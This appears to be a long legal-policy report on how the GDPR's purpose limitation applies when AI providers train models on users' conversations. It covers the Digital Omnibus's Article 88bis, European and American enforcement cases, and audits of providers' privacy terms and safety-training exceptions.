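| Special categories, Article 9 | Does an exception allow the use of health data? | None obviously does |
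| Minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Does the purpose require this item? | Probably not, if her edits or letters from volunteers would do |
| Right to object, Article 21 | Can the person stop it? | In principle, but he would have to know about it |

Most AI developers rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions that the controller should assess before processing the data. The controller must have a lawful, clearly articulated and present interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest. The third condition is usually called the balancing test.

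An interest is broader than a purpose. The EDPB's scraping guidelines describe an interest as the stake or benefit a company has in the processing. Earning money from a better assistant is an interest, and teaching a drafting tool to match the tone a user asks for is a purpose. The distinction is less clear for general-purpose models. When a model's use is still undecided, the EDPB recommends referring to the objective of its development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific, internal or external. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the EDPB's earlier opinion did not cover this point. "Commercial and external" may be enough to describe an interest, but it describes a purpose very poorly, and companies could easily use it as both.

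Data minimisation depends heavily on the purpose, because nobody can judge which data are necessary without knowing what they are for. The EDPB accepts that developers may train on very large amounts of data if they need them. A provider that wants to "improve AI" can argue that it needs every letter, while one that wants to correct the tone of its drafts would find that claim much harder to justify.

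People can use the right to object only if they know about the processing. Under Article 21, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interest on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. An opt-out button is often more generous because users don't have to give a reason, but it does not fix a purpose that is too vague or incompatible with the original one.

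### Whether the rule can survive machine learning

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that the GDPR's purpose rule cannot coexist with big data. Analysts find value in data by using them in ways that neither they nor the people the data describe imagined when the data were collected, so a company cannot announce its purposes beforehand without giving up much of that value. Zarsky expected that either companies would make the rule irrelevant or the rule would push Europe into less efficient analysis.

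Zarsky's argument is a serious objection to the strong form of the proposal, under which a system may learn only for declared purposes. It applies best to open-ended exploration, such as searching hospital records for unexpected correlations. Training a deployed assistant on its users is usually less open-ended. To build a reward signal and test the result before release, the provider has to decide what it wants the model to do better, and it could write that down. The argument is stronger after release, because the provider may discover only then that a model trained to write kinder letters is also good at recognising depression.

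Michèle Finck and Asia Biega reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They agreed that current practice conflicts with both principles, but argued that controllers could implement them, partly because many systems could work with far less data than they collect. They focused mainly on personalisation, profiling and automated decisions. A company that recommends films can measure how much accuracy it loses when it discards half of a user's history, and can justify what it keeps. This would be harder for a general assistant, which has no single measure of performance, but a provider could try it for email drafting alone.

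Both arguments concern data, and it is less clear how far the purpose rule extends to the model trained on them. For the EDPB, this depends on whether the model is anonymous. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or others are reasonably likely to use, and a model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can use. If the model fails this test, the GDPR applies to it, including the purpose rule. If it passes, its owner may use it even for purposes that only data protection law would have forbidden. Oddly, a developer that protects the brother's privacy very well during training thereby gains more freedom over what it does with the model.

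To close this gap, Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier propose in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024) that anyone who trains a model should have to define its purpose and be allowed to use it only for that purpose, whether or not the model contains personal data. They worry that a medical research group might train a model with patients' help, for example to detect psychiatric illness, and that an insurer or employer might later use it to assess applicants. This could do harm even if no patient's record leaked, and most of the people harmed would never have been patients of that group.

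Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal covers the use of the trained model, which existing purpose limitation covers only in part. The EU's AI Act addresses some of the same danger, since a company that turns a general model into a tool for screening job applicants takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. But the Act would regulate the screening tool, not forbid it on the ground that patients contributed to research. The harder problem for their proposal is how specific a declared purpose must be. Their rule forbids very little if a developer may declare that its model's purpose is to be a general-purpose assistant, but if that isn't allowed, they need to explain how anybody could lawfully offer one. Their approach seems much more practical for specialised models, or for an adapter that a company trains for one task.

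Industry groups mostly want more flexibility. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank whose members include large technology companies, argued in 2024 that developers should be able to state purposes broad enough to cover the range of useful applications a generative model may have. It also favoured treating model development as a purpose separate from any application. Narrowly stated purposes do have drawbacks. A provider that discovers a new safety problem may need old conversations to fix it, and users who are notified of every change will soon stop reading the notices.

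But the compatibility test already allows many such repairs, and the uncertainty that justifies broad purposes is greatest when a developer trains a new model from scratch. A company that collects conversations from a deployed email assistant knows what the assistant does, what users complain about and what the company hopes to correct. It therefore has less excuse for a vague purpose than a developer that scrapes the web, even though most official guidance is about scraping.

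### The Digital Omnibus and Article 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. *Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the difficulty behind this proposal: regulators accept AI development as a legitimate interest, but companies often find it hard to rely on in practice. The think tank CERRE welcomed the change in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), saying that it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European AI, although other parts of the package might bring some of it back.

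In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor called the provision unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had turned against it by April. Similar language reappeared in a compromise text of 21 May, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). By September the Irish presidency had drafted a separate article, now numbered 88bis, which teachers' unions attacked in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the article as part of its negotiating position (ST 14756/2026).

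The campaign group noyb, which Max Schrems chairs, considers the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the text would make processing personal data in the context of AI automatically lawful, so companies could use almost anything they have collected over the past decades, including old chats, without asking. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, instead reads Article 88bis as letting companies process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which still requires a balancing test. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, together with a right to object.

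If the article refers to Article 6(1)(f) in this way, "automatically" is too strong, because a company cannot invoke that provision without the half that protects the people concerned. Noyb also describes Germany as supporting the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with Rudl's report that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

Noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. It points out that the Council refers to the existing right to object and the existing duty to take technical and organisational measures, both of which would apply anyway. This protects users less than the Commission's version, which offered an unconditional right to object to AI training. An explicit article could also affect the balancing test without abolishing it. When a regulator weighed the brother's privacy against a provider's business, the provider's lawyers would certainly point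 out that legislators had singled out AI development as an interest worth naming.

Article 88bis concerns the legal basis, and neither noyb nor Cornelißen reports any change to the compatibility factors in Article 6(4). Those factors would still apply to the old data that noyb warns about. A company that collected chats ten years ago to deliver messages would have a clearer legal basis for training on them, but it would still have to show that training, as a new purpose, is compatible with the original one. The compatibility test offers little protection for conversations collected from now on, with or without the new article, because companies can declare training as a purpose at the start.

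Changes to the research exception could do more to weaken purpose limitation. The Commission proposed that further processing for research should count as compatible with the original purpose regardless of Article 6(4), and that research could also serve a commercial interest. The Council of the EU, in a compromise text of February 2026, called for research to be methodical, systematic and of high quality, but accepted that it may take place in industry. If product development qualified as research under such a definition, a provider would not need to declare that purpose in advance or justify it as compatible with the original one.

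The package would also loosen the rules on health data. Cornelißen describes an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets incidentally. A company using the exception must not collect such data on purpose. It must delete any it finds, or keep them out of the model's answers if it cannot delete them. In May the draft still excluded data collected through "prompts" from this exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. That exclusion would protect the brother if his sister pasted his letter into a chat. Cornelißen's summary of the October position does not mention the exclusion.

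None of this is law yet, and until Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text, Articles 5, 6 and 9 apply as they stand to training on user conversations. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the other two institutions. Opposition extends beyond campaigners. In *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, Kitson (2026) reports that 64% of the 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

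## The enforcement record on reusing user data for AI training

European regulators have mostly dealt with training on user data by negotiating with companies, and have published few reasoned decisions. The latest example is the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), which followed some weeks of talks in which several companies gave up plans to train on private messages. The commission called such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and said it does not comply with the GDPR.

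The regulator did not explain how it reached this strong conclusion. It named no article and no company, and it did not publish the commitments. Training on the sick brother's email could breach the purpose rule, but it could also breach the rules on legal basis, health data or transparency, and what companies do next depends on which rule applies. A provider might try to fix an undeclared purpose by announcing the training before the user connects her mailbox, but an announcement would not help if private correspondence is off limits altogether. The regulator's wording suggests that it is, though a company could still argue that the only problem is the undeclared purpose.

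The regulator was less absolute about health data and other sensitive information, which companies may use for training if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data, and talks continue. The regulator also reminded people that they can opt out of training, but this does little to help the brother.

### Negotiated changes in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles most AI products through supervision, which its September 2026 report on supervising AI describes as voluntary, separate from its formal inquiries, and meant to influence a product before any processing starts. When it published the report, the DPC (2026) said that it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and that most of these engagements ended in recommendations.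 Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that share.

Purpose limitation appears in neither the improvements that the regulator lists nor the report's chapter headings. Transparency was at issue in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some of that work may have dealt with purposes indirectly, because the GDPR's transparency rules require companies to tell people what they will use data for. The regulator has also insisted that a company must explain its processing beforehand, and that a later explanation does not make up for failing to do so. But a company can clearly announce a new purpose without showing that it is compatible with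 the old one.

In March 2025 LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission that it wanted to start training its own generative models on European members' data that November. According to the regulator's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), LinkedIn then agreed to use less data from a shorter period, do more to exclude members under 18, filter out potentially sensitive material such as trade union content, and explain the opt-out better. The regulator saw no need for further intervention at that point, but stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant.

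The compatibility test in Article 6(4) is meant to settle questions such as whether a company may now train a text generator on the work history a member uploaded years ago to find a job. The regulator reports making recommendations to LinkedIn on transparency, minimisation, sensitive data and minors, but reports none on compatibility.

The regulator's dealings with Meta followed a similar course. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the regulator's request, and it submitted new documents in February 2025. Meta then gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, told them how to make all their old posts private, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The regulator did not approve the training in this case either.

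Negotiation is fast, but it sets no precedent and rarely leads to a penalty. LinkedIn changed its plan in about eight months, before training began, while a formal inquiry into X that the Irish regulator opened in April 2025 was still gathering information at the end of that year. The regulator imposed €530.8 million in fines in 2025, almost all on TikTok for transferring data to China, and none for training AI.

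Early review can also miss the harder problem, which is how an agent affects people other than its user. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025, the regulator examined the company's risk assessment and asked for a technical demonstration. The changes the regulator reports were to help pages and on-screen notices, which tell the user more about what the agent does but do nothing for the people who write to the user. Those people's position became a central concern in the statement of December 2026.

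### Public posts: X and Meta

The regulator went to court over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and offers on the social network X. X had used Europeans' public posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024 to train it. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* recounts that X had shared a risk assessment and its analysis of legitimate interest with the regulator. The problem was that X introduced the safeguards months after the processing began, and even then not for all users at once.

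On 8 August the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop the processing, using an urgent power it had never used before. According to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog* (2024), the regulator alleged that X had refused to stop the processing or delay the next version of Grok. X denied any breach and called the orders "draconian", but it suspended the processing. In September it gave a permanent undertaking to delete the posts from those months and not to process them. Its lawyer told the court that X had already deleted them. The court then struck out the case without deciding whether the training had been lawful.

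The undertaking, as The Journal reports it, covers the posts but not the model. The judge had observed, in remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) later published, that the data was already being used to train Grok, apparently the first version. If so, X removed the posts after at least some of the training was done. The court never addressed whether anything can reliably remove the posts' influence from the model's weights.

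The Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC) also examined X's training on users' public posts, in an informal preliminary investigation that focused on transparency and opt-outs. The FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* records that he closed the investigation and that users can object to the training.

On the day its case ended, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for what became Opinion 28/2024. It asked when a model contains personal data and how companies can justify training under legitimate interest. Matheson's *EDPB publishes eagerly anticipated opinion on AI models* attributes the opinion's lack of depth on purpose limitation to the scope of those questions.

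The Data Protection Commission's formal inquiry into Grok's training may yet help to fill the gap. The Commission named lawfulness and transparency among the issues when it opened the inquiry (Data Protection Commission, 2025), and its annual report adds purpose limitation. A finding on purpose limitation would establish whether a company may train a language model on posts that people wrote for other users of a social network. Because the posts were public, the finding would not settle whether companies may train on private conversations, but the reasoning would probably apply to them even more strongly.

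X came to the regulator's attention again in November 2026. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a POLITICO report that X had trained models on information its agent, Grok Bot, gathered about other people, and that X suspended this after the regulator asked. It is unclear whether the December statement includes X, because it concerns plans that companies dropped, and X had reportedly already trained on the material. Neither account mentions what happens to the models trained on it.

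In May 2025 a German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, brought urgent proceedings in the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training on users' posts, a few days before it was due to start. The court refused. After a summary examination, it held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest because it needed large amounts of data that it could not fully anonymise, and because users could object or make their posts private. The court also did not consider the sensitive data that the posts would inevitably contain a reason to stop Meta.

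The Cologne ruling favours companies, but it supports only limited conclusions because the court made a provisional assessment, under time pressure, about posts that anyone could already read. A person who shares a holiday photograph publicly has a much weaker claim to confidentiality than a brother who writes to his sister.

### Conversations with chatbots

Fewer cases concern what people type to a chatbot. In the most prominent one, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had not informed people properly. It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting a data breach and for lacking age checks, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so it is weak support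 for any rule about training.

An EDPB taskforce coordinated the national investigations of ChatGPT. According to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the taskforce's preliminary views covered lawfulness, fairness, accuracy, transparency and people's rights over their data. The taskforce treated training on users' prompts and training on text collected elsewhere as separate stages, each needing its own justification. It separated them to assess the legal basis, not to ask whether someone who types a question to get an answer has supplied it for training.

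The Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. It again found no proper legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age checks, and it opened a separate investigation into how the company trains the underlying model. The fine did not depend on purpose limitation, though Replika would be a revealing test of it. Its users confide in a simulated friend for company or comfort, and it is far from obvious that improving a commercial product is compatible with that purpose.

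The Belgian authority examined the substance more closely in November 2026, in a case about an app for creating personalised chatbots. Autorité de protection des données' *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* distinguishes ordinary conversations from those that reveal sensitive matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. For ordinary conversations, the authority accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in making its chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, because users can reasonably expect this and the company had put several safeguards in place. For sensitive conversations, it found that the company needed explicit consent and did not have it. It also found that the company had explained its training poorly.

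The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply. If the company misses that deadline, it faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day, or €730,000 over a year, a modest sum for a large provider. The parties have 30 days to appeal. The authority's announcement mentions no order to delete or retrain a model, even though the company had trained on sensitive data without the necessary consent.

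This is probably the most useful European decision for providers of assistants, because it permits one part of their practice and forbids another. The permitted purpose was fairly narrow, since the company used conversations with its chatbots to improve those chatbots. That permission does not necessarily extend to building an unrelated product. The prohibition will be hard to comply with, because the company has to recognise a sensitive conversation before it can keep it out of training, and people mention illnesses without warning. The woman's explicit consent also would not cover her brother's letter if she pasted it into such a chatbot.

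### Two rulings from the Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with purpose limitation more directly, in a case that did not involve AI. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the records of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault in 2018. It left the copy in place until an ethical hacker got into it the following year and reported the weakness. The Hungarian authority fined the company, and a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the GDPR.

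In its judgment of October 2022 (C-77/21), the Court allowed such copying where testing and repairs are compatible with the original purpose. It pointed to a close link between the two in Digi's case, because the company had collected the records to perform its contracts with customers, and faults in the database could harm the service they were paying for. But Digi could not keep the copy after finishing the tests, because a separate rule limits how long companies may store data.

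Under the Court's reasoning about close links, a provider could more easily justify training its assistant on misdirected emails to repair it than training a general model on them. Digi, however, could delete its test database when the work was over. A provider can also delete its copy of the emails after training, but the changed weights, which were the reason for making the copy, remain in use.

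In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, Max Schrems complained that Meta analysed data from on and off its platform to target advertising at him. The Court of Justice held that data minimisation forbids a social network from using all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. Schrems had also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation collected elsewhere. The Austrian court had framed this second question partly in terms of purpose limitation, but the Court of Justice answered it under the rule on sensitive data.

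A provider that kept every conversation indefinitely and trained on all of it to "improve our services" would be vulnerable to the same reasoning, because the Court objected to the absence of any limit, and a purpose as broad as service improvement doesn't set one. The provider would still have a real difference to point to, since training pools people's data while advertising singles them out.

### Deleting the model

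American regulators have taken the step that European ones have so far avoided. The United States has no general equivalent of purpose limitation, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on a law against unfair and deceptive practices. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company also kept photos from closed accounts and used faces from users' pictures to develop face recognition technology it offered to businesses.

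The FTC's final order of 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos of former users, the face data it had derived without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The reasoning behind deleting the models and algorithms is that a company loses very little by deleting data it should not have used if it may keep what it learned from that data.

In 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely, failing to delete them fully when parents asked, and using them to improve Alexa's speech recognition. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings, and stop using voice data to create or improve its products once people had asked it to delete that data. It did not have to delete Alexa's existing models.

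The two orders differ partly because the law and the facts differed, and probably also because of scale. Everalbum was a small company whose recognition models did one job, while Alexa's speech system served millions of households and had learned from many sources besides the disputed recordings. A general assistant's model would also have many users and many sources of training data, so a regulator would have to decide whether some unlawful training data justifies withdrawing a service that people depend on. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepts that European authorities may order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data if lesser measures would not be enough.

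The American approach can also come close to enforcing declared purposes, because a law against deception holds a company to what it told its users, however vague that was. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million because it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and then used them for targeted advertising. The settlement came with a privacy order, which X, as Twitter is now called, has asked the FTC to end. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that the company says the order blocks its AI work, although Grok still trains on American users' posts by default. The FTC opened the request to public comment in June.

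### How often purpose limitation decided the outcome

| Case | Data reused | What the outcome rested on | Remedy | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish commitments on agents, 2026 | Private messages | No article named | Commitments not to train | None reported |
| X in the Irish High Court, 2024 | Public posts | No ruling on the GDPR | Undertaking to delete the posts | None reported |
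| Irish inquiry into X, since 2025 | Public posts | Undecided; covers lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency | None yet | None yet |
| LinkedIn in Ireland, 2025 | Members' data | No formal decision | Less data, more filters, clearer notices | None |
| Meta in Ireland, 2024–2025 | Public posts | No formal decision | A pause, then notices, an objection form and filters | None |
| Meta in Cologne, 2025 | Public posts | Legitimate interest | Court refused an injunction | None |
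| OpenAI in Italy, 2024 | Personal data, including users' | Legal basis and transparency, among others | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 | None |
| Replika in Italy, 2025 | Users' personal data | Legal basis, transparency and age checks | €5 million fine | None |
| Belgian chatbot order, 2026 | Conversations | Sensitive data and transparency | Reprimand and order to comply | None announced |
| Digi, 2022 | Customer records | Purpose limitation and storage limitation | Guidance to the Hungarian court | No model involved |
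| *Schrems v Meta*, 2024 | Data used for advertising | Minimisation and sensitive data | Guidance to the Austrian court | No model involved |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos | Deception | Deletion of data and models | Deletion ordered |
| Alexa, 2023 | Children's voice recordings | Children's privacy law and deception | $25 million, deletion of recordings, limits on reuse | Existing models kept |
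| Twitter, 2022 | Phone numbers and email addresses | Deception | $150 million and a privacy order | No model involved |

Eleven of these fourteen cases concern training a model, and no authority has publicly based its conclusion in any of the eleven on purpose limitation. The Irish inquiry into X could become the first case where one does. Only Digi was decided on that principle, and the Court's answer largely favoured reuse.

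One explanation is that regulators choose the violation that is easiest to prove. They can establish poor transparency by reading a privacy notice, and if a company never identified a legal basis, they don't need to compare its old purpose with its new one. The balancing test for legitimate interest also includes users' reasonable expectations, which overlaps with the compatibility test. The Belgian authority considered those expectations as part of the balancing test, so it may have assessed much of what a compatibility test would cover.

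A less comfortable explanation is that the purpose rule has little force once a company has announced that it will train on user data. Meta and LinkedIn notified users and let them opt out, and the regulator then concentrated on whether the notices and opt-outs worked. Notice and an opt-out may be all the rule requires for new posts, but the reuse of older posts should still have to pass the compatibility test. The authorities have not said publicly why they did not press this point, and their silence is poor evidence of whether such reuse is compatible.

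Almost all of the remedies restrict which data enter training. Everalbum had to delete its models, but no authority in these cases required a company to show that training on user data had changed only the behaviour it meant to change. Nothing in the record addresses the concern that pooled ratings will make an assistant more flattering.

### Checking a commitment from outside

The Irish commitments of December 2026 may well protect more people than any of the fines, since they apply to several large companies at once and stop the training before it starts. But outsiders cannot tell what the companies promised. A commitment not to train on "private communications" might or might not cover an agent's summary of an email, a draft reply that repeats the brother's diagnosis, or a rating of that draft. Google's distinction between training on an inbox and training on excerpts from it shows how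 much can depend on such wording. The regulator says it will work to ensure that companies uphold their commitments, and will act further if necessary.

The regulator will depend heavily on what the companies tell it. It required Meta to report on its own safeguards after a training run with European data, and LinkedIn to do so within five months of starting. Most companies presumably report honestly, but they can be wrong about their own systems, even about where data is stored, which is much simpler to establish than the origin of a change in a model's weights. During the Irish inquiry into transfers of data to China, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers there. In April 2025 it told the regulator that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, a problem it had discovered two months earlier.

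Prompting the model is not a reliable check either. If it reproduces a private letter, the output is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data, but a model can learn from a letter without ever reproducing it. An inspector would do better to examine the provider's records of what went into each training run and trace a sample of items back to their source. The Irish regulator can carry out on-site inspections, and it inspected TikTok's offices in November 2025 as part of a second inquiry. Such an inspection could establish whether private messages were used in training, provided that the company kept adequate records and labelled the messages correctly when it collected them.

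## Policy audits and surveys of what companies declare and users expect

Few outsiders see a provider's training records, so most of what they know about its purposes comes from its published terms. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the terms of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team coded 28 documents by hand, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and a second person reviewed each coder's work. The main privacy policies often left out how a company trains on chats, so the team also followed links to notices and help pages, and needed six documents for OpenAI alone.

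They concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, this conclusion rests on a notice inside its chatbot, because its written policies did not mention AI training. Four of the six appeared to train on teenagers' chats. Google asked teenagers to opt in. The team inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because they accept users from the age of 13 and announce no special treatment for teenagers.

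A policy describes what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. King and colleagues read "may train" as "trains" unless the company rules it out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it is weak evidence of what a training set contains. Even careful readers can struggle with these policies. According to the study's text, Google offers no clear way to opt out, but the summary table lists Google as offering one.

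### What the terms allow

The declared purposes are broad. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists nine, including providing the service, improving it, personalising it, showing ads to users on the Free and Go plans, and preventing misuse. It gives training as an example of improvement. Elsewhere OpenAI says that training on shared content makes its models more accurate, better at solving users' problems, more capable overall and safer, which covers nearly every reason to train a model.

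The table compares five companies' terms for consumer accounts. The entries for Meta and Microsoft come from the Stanford audit and describe May 2025.

| Company | Training on chats | How long it keeps chats | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Connected Google apps only through feedback, pasted or uploaded material, or ChatGPT's own replies |
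| Anthropic | Users choose, and training is allowed unless they switch it off | Up to five years if they allow training, otherwise 30 days | Connected sources only if copied into the chat |
| Google | On while the user lets Google save activity | 18 months by default, three years if a reviewer has read them | Connected apps, but not the Gmail inbox directly |
| Meta (2025) | On by default, with no clear opt-out | No fixed limit | Posts, photos and captions, but not private messages |
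| Microsoft (2025) | On by default, with an opt-out | Not indefinitely | Bing, MSN and interactions with ads, but not the contents of uploaded files |

Deleting a chat does not always remove it from training. OpenAI erases a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but according to its *How long do you store my data?*, the chat remains in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

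Organisations get better terms than individuals. OpenAI excludes business, university and healthcare workspaces from training by default, and Anthropic has separate terms for commercial customers. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that training is on by default even for individuals who pay for Plus or Pro, so King and colleagues are not quite right to describe a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy by default.

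An assistant's memory can hold information from a mailbox even when the mailbox is excluded from training. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the company may use information from a connected Gmail account to personalise later chats if memory is on, and disconnecting the account does not delete memories already saved. A user who disconnects her mailbox might therefore still see a detail from it, such as her brother's illness, in a later answer.

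Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* describes training on Gemini assistant activity, including data from connected apps, if the user lets Google save it. It is unclear how far this still applies in the EU, where several unnamed companies have promised the Data Protection Commission not to train on private messages.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Before its 2025 change of terms, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in, apart from chats that users reported or that its systems flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose in a pop-up window. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

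Anthropic presented its new data policy as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the policy allowed training on users' data unless they disabled it. Both descriptions are fair. Every user had to face the question, which is better than a default hidden in a menu, but anyone who accepted the terms without switching the setting off had allowed training.

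The change covered only new or resumed chats. This respected the original purpose better than training on the whole archive would have, since people had written their older chats under a promise that Anthropic would not normally train on them. Resumed chats are still a weak point because Anthropic may use the entire conversation, so a user who added one question to an old chat might release everything above it for training.

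The setting also combines two purposes. Anthropic told users that their chats would help it detect scams and abuse, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. Someone who is willing to help detect scams and abuse but does not want to improve a commercial product cannot agree to one without the other.

### Safety as a purpose of its own

Providers also use chats to train systems that detect misuse, sometimes regardless of the user's settings. These systems are typically models that estimate whether a conversation breaks the provider's rules. Training them requires examples of real abuse and of harmless conversations that look similar, such as a novelist asking about poisons. If users could opt out of this training, people planning fraud would have the strongest reason to do so, and the provider would lose the examples it most needs.

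Anthropic may train models for its safeguards team on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has turned training off. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the scores from its automated checks for up to seven. An earlier Anthropic policy, in place before the 2025 change, made training opt-in but already contained this exception for flagged chats.

A later version of the clause, preserved by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, also allowed Anthropic to use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research". That purpose is much broader than detecting misuse, because it includes research on how to make a model more honest and a good deal of other work on how Claude behaves.

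OpenAI has a similar exception that covers fewer situations. Its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, support more sensitive work. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on personal accounts to improve its models even if the user has opted out, which it says helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The opt-out still applies to the user's other activity. This is closer to a properly specified purpose, although the exception allows OpenAI to use the content to improve its models, and strengthening safeguards is only its stated reason.

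A narrow purpose rule would hinder misuse detection fairly little if providers declared it in advance, since even the strong form of purpose limitation allows declared uses. The difficulty would come from kinds of misuse that nobody had foreseen. Suppose criminals began using an assistant to write letters in the voice of a sick relative who needs money, and the existing detector missed them. The best training examples would be in unflagged chats. Under the strong form, a provider that had declared only that it trains detectors on flagged chats could not use them, and would have to invent examples or wait for new ones while the fraud continued. The weak form would probably allow the provider to use the old chats, because training the detector would be a compatible purpose.

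A broad safety purpose also has drawbacks, because automated systems make mistakes. If the sick brother wrote that he saw no point in going on, his letter might trigger a self-harm filter. Anthropic could then keep the exchange and train a detector on it, even though his sister had turned training off and neither had done anything wrong.

The amount of data that safety work requires depends partly on engineering. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) introduced a rule requiring the company to keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to support safety work. The rule also applied to business customers, and Anthropic told them they could not use these models under a zero-data-retention agreement.

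Less than three months later, Anthropic withdrew its data retention requirement after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had recently announced a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs, so some monitoring can evidently work without stored conversations. But a detector that discards each chat after checking it leaves no examples for training the next detector, so this kind of monitoring does not fully replace keeping flagged chats.

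### People who read the chats

Training on conversations often involves human readers, which many users may not expect. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors read real chats and rate ChatGPT's replies for an OpenAI project codenamed Lily. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, though it acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers.

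However, the contractors can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where she may live. A user might have let ChatGPT remember her city so that it could suggest nearby clinics, and a contractor grading an unrelated answer would then see the city.

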